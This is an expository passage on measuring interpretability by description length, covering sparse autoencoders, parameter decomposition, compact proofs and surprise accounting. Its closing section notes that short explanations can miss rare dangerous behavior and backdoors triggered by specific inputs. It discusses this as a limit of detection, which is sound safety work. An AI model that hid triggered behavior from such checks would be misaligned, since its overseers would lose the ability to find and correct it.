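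Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size shortens the code and makes the circuits smaller, but it does not improve every measure of interpretability. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace each node's activity with just two values, on and off, since a reader would then not have to explain its strength. This generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights. The two-value test is also an imperfect measure, because one node in the bracket circuit has three levels (for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list) and is still easy to understand.

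Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found a similar conflict when they restricted sparse autoencoder features to zero or one. The features became easier to interpret on average, but they reproduced the model's activity less accurately. The binary autoencoders also had more uninterpretable features that responded to a very large share of inputs. After an adjustment for how often features respond, ordinary features scored slightly better than binary ones. Quirke and colleagues suggest that mixed meanings may be impossible to eliminate from neural activity.

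## Measuring the length of explanations

To measure an explanation's length, researchers must first choose a language to state it in and decide how accurate it must be. They have done this for several kinds of explanation, including lists of the features active in a network, sets of components that make up its weights, and proofs about its accuracy.

### Features in a model's activity

In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder computes the strength of each feature on an input, and most of these strengths are usually zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed direction for that feature and adds the results to approximate the model's activity. Researchers usually train these autoencoders to be accurate while using few features at a time. In the extreme, this goal favors an enormous dictionary (the full list of features) with a separate entry for every possible input, which would explain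 nothing.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) instead treats the autoencoder as a two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the nonzero feature strengths for each input. The explanation is faithful if the receiver's rebuilt activity is within a chosen tolerance of the original. The tolerance can also be a limit on how much the model's loss rises when the rebuilt activity replaces the original. The MDL-SAE (minimum description length sparse autoencoder) is the autoencoder that meets the tolerance with the shortest message.

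If L₀ of the D features in the dictionary are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for one input takes at most

L₀ · (B + log₂D) bits.

An openly available autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. With 7 bits per strength, the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. The table compares this with two extremes:

| Description of the activity on one token | Numbers sent | Bits |
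|---|---|---|
| All 768 numbers in the layer, no autoencoder | 768 | 5,376 |
| Dictionary of 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| Dictionary with an entry for every text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

The last dictionary needs only one active feature, but naming it takes 128 × log₂50,257 = 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits here because they multiply the 1,999 bits by the 7 bits for the strength, although their formula adds them. The ordinary dictionary gives the shortest message either way. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activity, while the other two descriptions are exact.

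Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active feature. In the GPT-2 example, this shortens the message only if it reduces the number of active features from 65 to 62 or fewer. The formula gives an upper limit because it includes the order in which the sender lists the features. That order doesn't matter, and a code that leaves it out would save log₂(65!), or about 300 bits, for 65 features.

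These figures don't include the decoder, which would take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, as much as the messages for 110,000 tokens. Its share of the total becomes negligible over billions of tokens, but a person who wants to understand the features still has to study the whole dictionary.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, all with about the same error, and rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits. Small dictionaries with many active features learned dots and fragments. Very large dictionaries with few active features learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. The shortest messages came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

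The result is encouraging because nothing in the code refers to strokes. But the evidence that these features are more interpretable comes from the researchers' own inspection of a sample, and the experiment used small images, not a language model's activity. Finding the best dictionary also requires training many autoencoders, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

### When a feature should split

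Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Description length gives a rule for when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose that properties A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can have one feature for each, or three features that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The table shows the average number of bits needed to say which features are present, with a separate code for each feature:

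| How often A and B occur together | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% of inputs (closely related) | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

Using three features always lowers the average number of active features, so training for sparsity alone favors splitting in both cases. Description length favors splitting only when A and B often occur together.

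Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, meaning that a reader must be able to understand each feature on its own and combine the results. Studying features in pairs would be impractical, since a dictionary of 25,000 features has 312 million pairs. Ordinary autoencoders meet the condition in the sense that their decoders add up the features. Features arranged in a tree also meet it, and can have a shorter code. For example, the sender can first say whether an input mentions an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird.

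### Components of the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity but not the computation that produces it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide the weights themselves into components, each a complete set of values for all the weights. They set three requirements:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
- The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.
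- Each component should be simple, which means that its matrices have low rank and that it involves few layers.

For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in small changes to many weights across several layers. Ideally, one component would contain all those changes. Removing that component would affect only the network's answers about the sky.

With C components, the description length for one input is the sum, over the components that the network uses on it, of

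α · rank + log₂C bits.

The log₂C bits identify the component. The rank is the total over all the component's matrices, and α is the number of bits used to specify how strongly each rank-one piece contributes. A rank-one matrix's output depends on only one direction in its input and always lies along a single direction.

The formula also determines when two pieces should count as one component. Merging them saves one name whenever both are active, but wastes α bits whenever only one is. Merging therefore shortens the description if both pieces are active in more than α/(α + log₂C) of the cases where at least one is. With 100 components and α = 8, this is about 55%. If α were zero, all the components would merge and the explanation would be the original network. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

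An explanation can use few components that add up to the original weights and still be unfaithful. Suppose that 99 components are specialist networks unrelated to the original, each good at one task, and the hundredth is the original weights minus the sum of the other 99. One specialist is then enough for each input, although none corresponds to anything in the original network. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require that removing any combination of the unused components, wholly or in part, leave the output nearly the same.

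Testing every combination of components would take too long, so attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes on each input. It then runs the network with only the components that contribute most and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two further penalties push the components to sum to the original network's weights and to have low rank.

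### What the toy models showed

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One of these, from Elhage and colleagues, stores five features in two numbers. The method found a component for each feature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the correct direction, where 1 is a perfect match, but the components were about 11% too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, could have found at most two components, because the matrix has rank two.

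A second network had only 50 neurons but approximated 100 simple functions, one for each input. The method found components that each computed one function, although the functions shared neurons. When the researchers removed half the components at random, the output changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but a lot if they removed those too. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this happened more often when the neurons were divided between two layers.

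The method needed extensive tuning and often failed with slightly different settings. The researchers describe the decomposition they present for a hand-built network as cherry-picked from many runs. Gradients can also give inaccurate estimates of a component's importance, and the rank penalty makes a computation spread over several layers look more complex than the same computation in one layer.

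*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces the gradients with random tests. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a small function for each piece to predict its importance on an input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, so a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount and a piece with importance 1 stays unchanged. The output must stay close to the original, and a penalty keeps the predicted importance low, so a piece can avoid random shrinking only if the network needs it.

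This method also needs less memory. A rank-one piece of a 1,000 × 50 matrix takes 1,050 numbers to store instead of 50,000. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy models and in two harder ones, without making the components too small. But a mechanism that spans several layers now appears as separate pieces that someone has to group. This was easy in the toy models because the researchers knew the right groups. Larger models will need an automatic grouping method and probably more stable training.

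### A short account that needs a large file

The length in parameter decomposition is very different from the size of a compressed weight file. Braun and colleagues decomposed 100,000 weights of the network with 50 neurons, which take up 3.2 million bits at 32 bits each. Their 130 trained components, some of which went unused, contain 13 million numbers when stored in full, or 416 million bits. But on average only one of the 100 inputs is active at a time. If each function has a single component with one rank-one matrix on each side of the neurons, the length per input with α = 8 is 2 × 8 + log₂130, or about 23 bits.

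The decomposition makes the file 130 times longer to keep the explanation of each input short. A compressor shortens the file regardless of how many parts of the network a reader must consider for one input. The 23 bits alone couldn't support a generalization bound, because a receiver needs the components to interpret them.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, parameter decomposition can't keep shortening its description by splitting features indefinitely. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix. An autoencoder-like method could describe the layer with more and more specialized features, each active on fewer inputs. In parameter decomposition, the components have to add up to that matrix, so according to Braun and colleagues, the best solution is a single component that does the whole multiplication.

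### Proofs as explanations

An explanation can also shorten the calculation needed to find out how often a network is right. One can run the network on every possible input, but a reader who understands it might need a much shorter calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures an explanation by the length of the proof it makes possible and the accuracy the proof guarantees.

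They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network has one attention head, which gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers has little effect.

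A proof consists of a general argument, which holds for any network of this kind, and a calculation on one network's weights. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
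| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same proof without an adjustment for parts that vary together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right on the inputs 10, 10, 63, 40 and 20, 20, 63, 40, it is also right on 10, 20, 63, 40. It's therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, which makes the proof about four million times shorter. The guarantee falls below the true accuracy because the proof counts some correct answers as possible errors.

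The two proofs at the bottom of the table take about the same number of operations but use different amounts of knowledge. Suppose that a network is right whenever the sum of two scores is positive. The scores are 5 and −4 in one situation and −5 and 6 in another, so the sum is 1 both times. A proof that takes the worst value of each score separately gets −5 − 4 = −9 and can't certify that the network is right. A proof that accounts for the scores changing together can treat most of that change as one quantity and so get close to the true worst case.

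Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for evaluating explanations of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced them. The test is strict because the proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Among the 151 networks, some types of proof that rely on a simplified description of attention gave better guarantees when that description was more accurate. For the type with the clearest trend, the description's accuracy explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

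Such a proof applies to a given network on a known input distribution. Unlike the Occam bound, it doesn't require a short description of the weights or a sample of training data.

The method's main difficulty is noise. In these networks, attention depends on a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. But simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives a bound on the total error that is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They also acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into the networks, which have one layer and perform a toy task.

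### Counting what remains surprising

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes from this work that proofs are too strict for large networks, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For instance, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in pi, but treating the digits as random gives the sensible estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC therefore wants explanations that assume parts of a network are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. The resulting estimate can change when someone finds more structure. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs did.

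ARC measures these explanations by surprise accounting, the method it later applied to the AlgZoo networks:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. ARC then adds one observation at a time:

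| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the first observation removes more than half of the surprise. The last observation shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so one input to the OR gate is always TRUE, and therefore so is its output. ARC built the circuit to have this property but otherwise at random, so a shorter explanation is unlikely to exist.

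A table of memorized facts is an adequate explanation by this measure if no other explanation has a lower total. This applies to the network that memorized random labels. ARC hopes eventually to find explanations automatically by adjusting their parameters to minimize total surprise, but the circuit only illustrates how to do the counting.

### The cost of interpreting the parts

All these measures leave out the cost of understanding a part once someone has isolated it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give this cost its own term:

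compositional description length = representation cost + interpretation cost.

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the parts of a network and how they connect. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to translate what the parts do into human terms, and it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest statement of the resulting explanation is no longer than the sum of the two.

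Their framework uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, to distinguish a network's structure from the functions its parts compute. An explanation of a part must agree with the function the part computes and be detailed enough for a reader to reconstruct that function within a chosen tolerance. Calling every part "a mathematical function" would be correct but not detailed enough. These requirements apply to every part, so an explanation can't meet them merely by predicting the network's final output.

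Researchers can then look for a different division into parts that leaves the network's overall function unchanged. Under the parsimony criterion, a division that takes fewer bits to describe gives a shorter explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in description as it adds in interpretation. Suppose a new division takes 10,000 fewer bits to describe. If its parts take 4,000 more bits to interpret, the total falls by 6,000. If they take 12,000 more, the total rises by 2,000.

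The criterion follows from the definition by rearranging terms, so its value depends on whether anyone can measure the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have had more success reducing the representation cost. They propose choosing a code that gives shorter codewords to parts people find easier to interpret, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the interpretation cost never rises when the code length falls, every compression satisfies the criterion. But designing such a code requires knowing which parts people find easier to interpret. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test a code on readers.

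They also cite a theorem that networks of moderate size can approximate any efficiently computable function by combining many small functions, each with only a few inputs. The theorem suggests that a manageable division into parts exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one or show that people would understand it.

### The choice of language

The length of an explanation, like the length of a weight code, depends on the chosen language, and changing the language can change which explanation is shortest. ARC counted 23 bits by treating each gate as equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With four equally likely kinds of gate, the same explanation would take 31 bits: 2 for the last gate, 15 for the NOT gates and 14 for the seven matching pairs.

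The number of bits used for each feature strength can also change which autoencoder gives the shorter message. Suppose we compare the GPT-2 autoencoder, which has 65 active features out of 25,000, with a hypothetical one that has 50 active features out of 1.6 million. With 4 bits per feature strength, the messages take 1,210 and 1,230 bits, so the smaller dictionary gives the shorter message. With 8 bits, they take 1,470 and 1,430 bits, so the larger dictionary does.

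Ayonrinde and colleagues partly answer this example by reducing the precision until the error reaches a tolerance, rather than choosing the precision freely. But someone still has to choose the tolerance, just as someone has to choose α in parameter decomposition.

Generalization bounds require the language to be fixed in advance, which also prevents researchers from adapting it to a favored explanation. But the language must also suit the explanation's readers, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that whether it does is subjective. They suggest that researchers who doubt that simple parts are easier to interpret can still use a code that favors simple parts, in the hope that they are. If they are not, Gauderis and colleagues argue, the code still works but is less efficient. Even so, its shortest explanation might not be the most understandable.

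### Parts without labels

The features of an autoencoder and the components of a set of weights are lists of numbers, so a reader who learns that feature 8,412 is active can't interpret that until someone has worked out what the feature represents. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that translating features into ordinary language is a further step.

Labels would add little to the length per input. If each of 25,000 features had a ten-word label at about 10 bits per word, the labels would take 2.5 million bits, as much as the messages for about 1,800 tokens. Finding and learning the labels would take much more effort than their length suggests, since reading them at one minute per feature would alone take more than 400 hours. A label's length also doesn't show whether it is correct.

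The interpretation cost of Gauderis and colleagues would include this work, and their reconstruction test would reject labels that are too vague. Compact proofs avoid the problem differently. If researchers misunderstand what part of a network does, a proof based on that misunderstanding gives a poor guarantee, whatever they call the part. But a proof about accuracy covers only accuracy, and most readers want labels to help them answer other questions.

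### Rare behavior

A short explanation may also leave out rare behavior. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million. An autoencoder could ignore the features behind this behavior and stay within the tolerance, because its average error would hardly rise. Parameter decomposition is stricter because its components must add up to all the weights, so one or more of them must contain the mechanism behind the behavior. But if the training data never trigger that mechanism, the decomposition will not show what it does.

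A compact proof can't leave out a failure in this way, because every input it doesn't certify counts as a possible error. But it may not identify the failure. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncertified, while the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average.

The usual reply is to change what the explanation must be faithful to. Gross and colleagues allow any performance measure that can be stated exactly, so a proof could give more weight to rare but harmful errors. Gauderis and colleagues let the user choose the inputs on which to measure faithfulness, including artificial ones that researchers create by intervening in the network. Both approaches help only if someone knows which errors or inputs matter. ARC expects to have to develop explanations alongside a model's training to account for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular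 trigger sets off.

Once someone has found an exception, identifying it among the 16.8 million inputs takes 24 bits, so an explanation that has to be right on every input can include a few exceptions and still be short. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a short explanation that fits every tested input may still be missing an exception.
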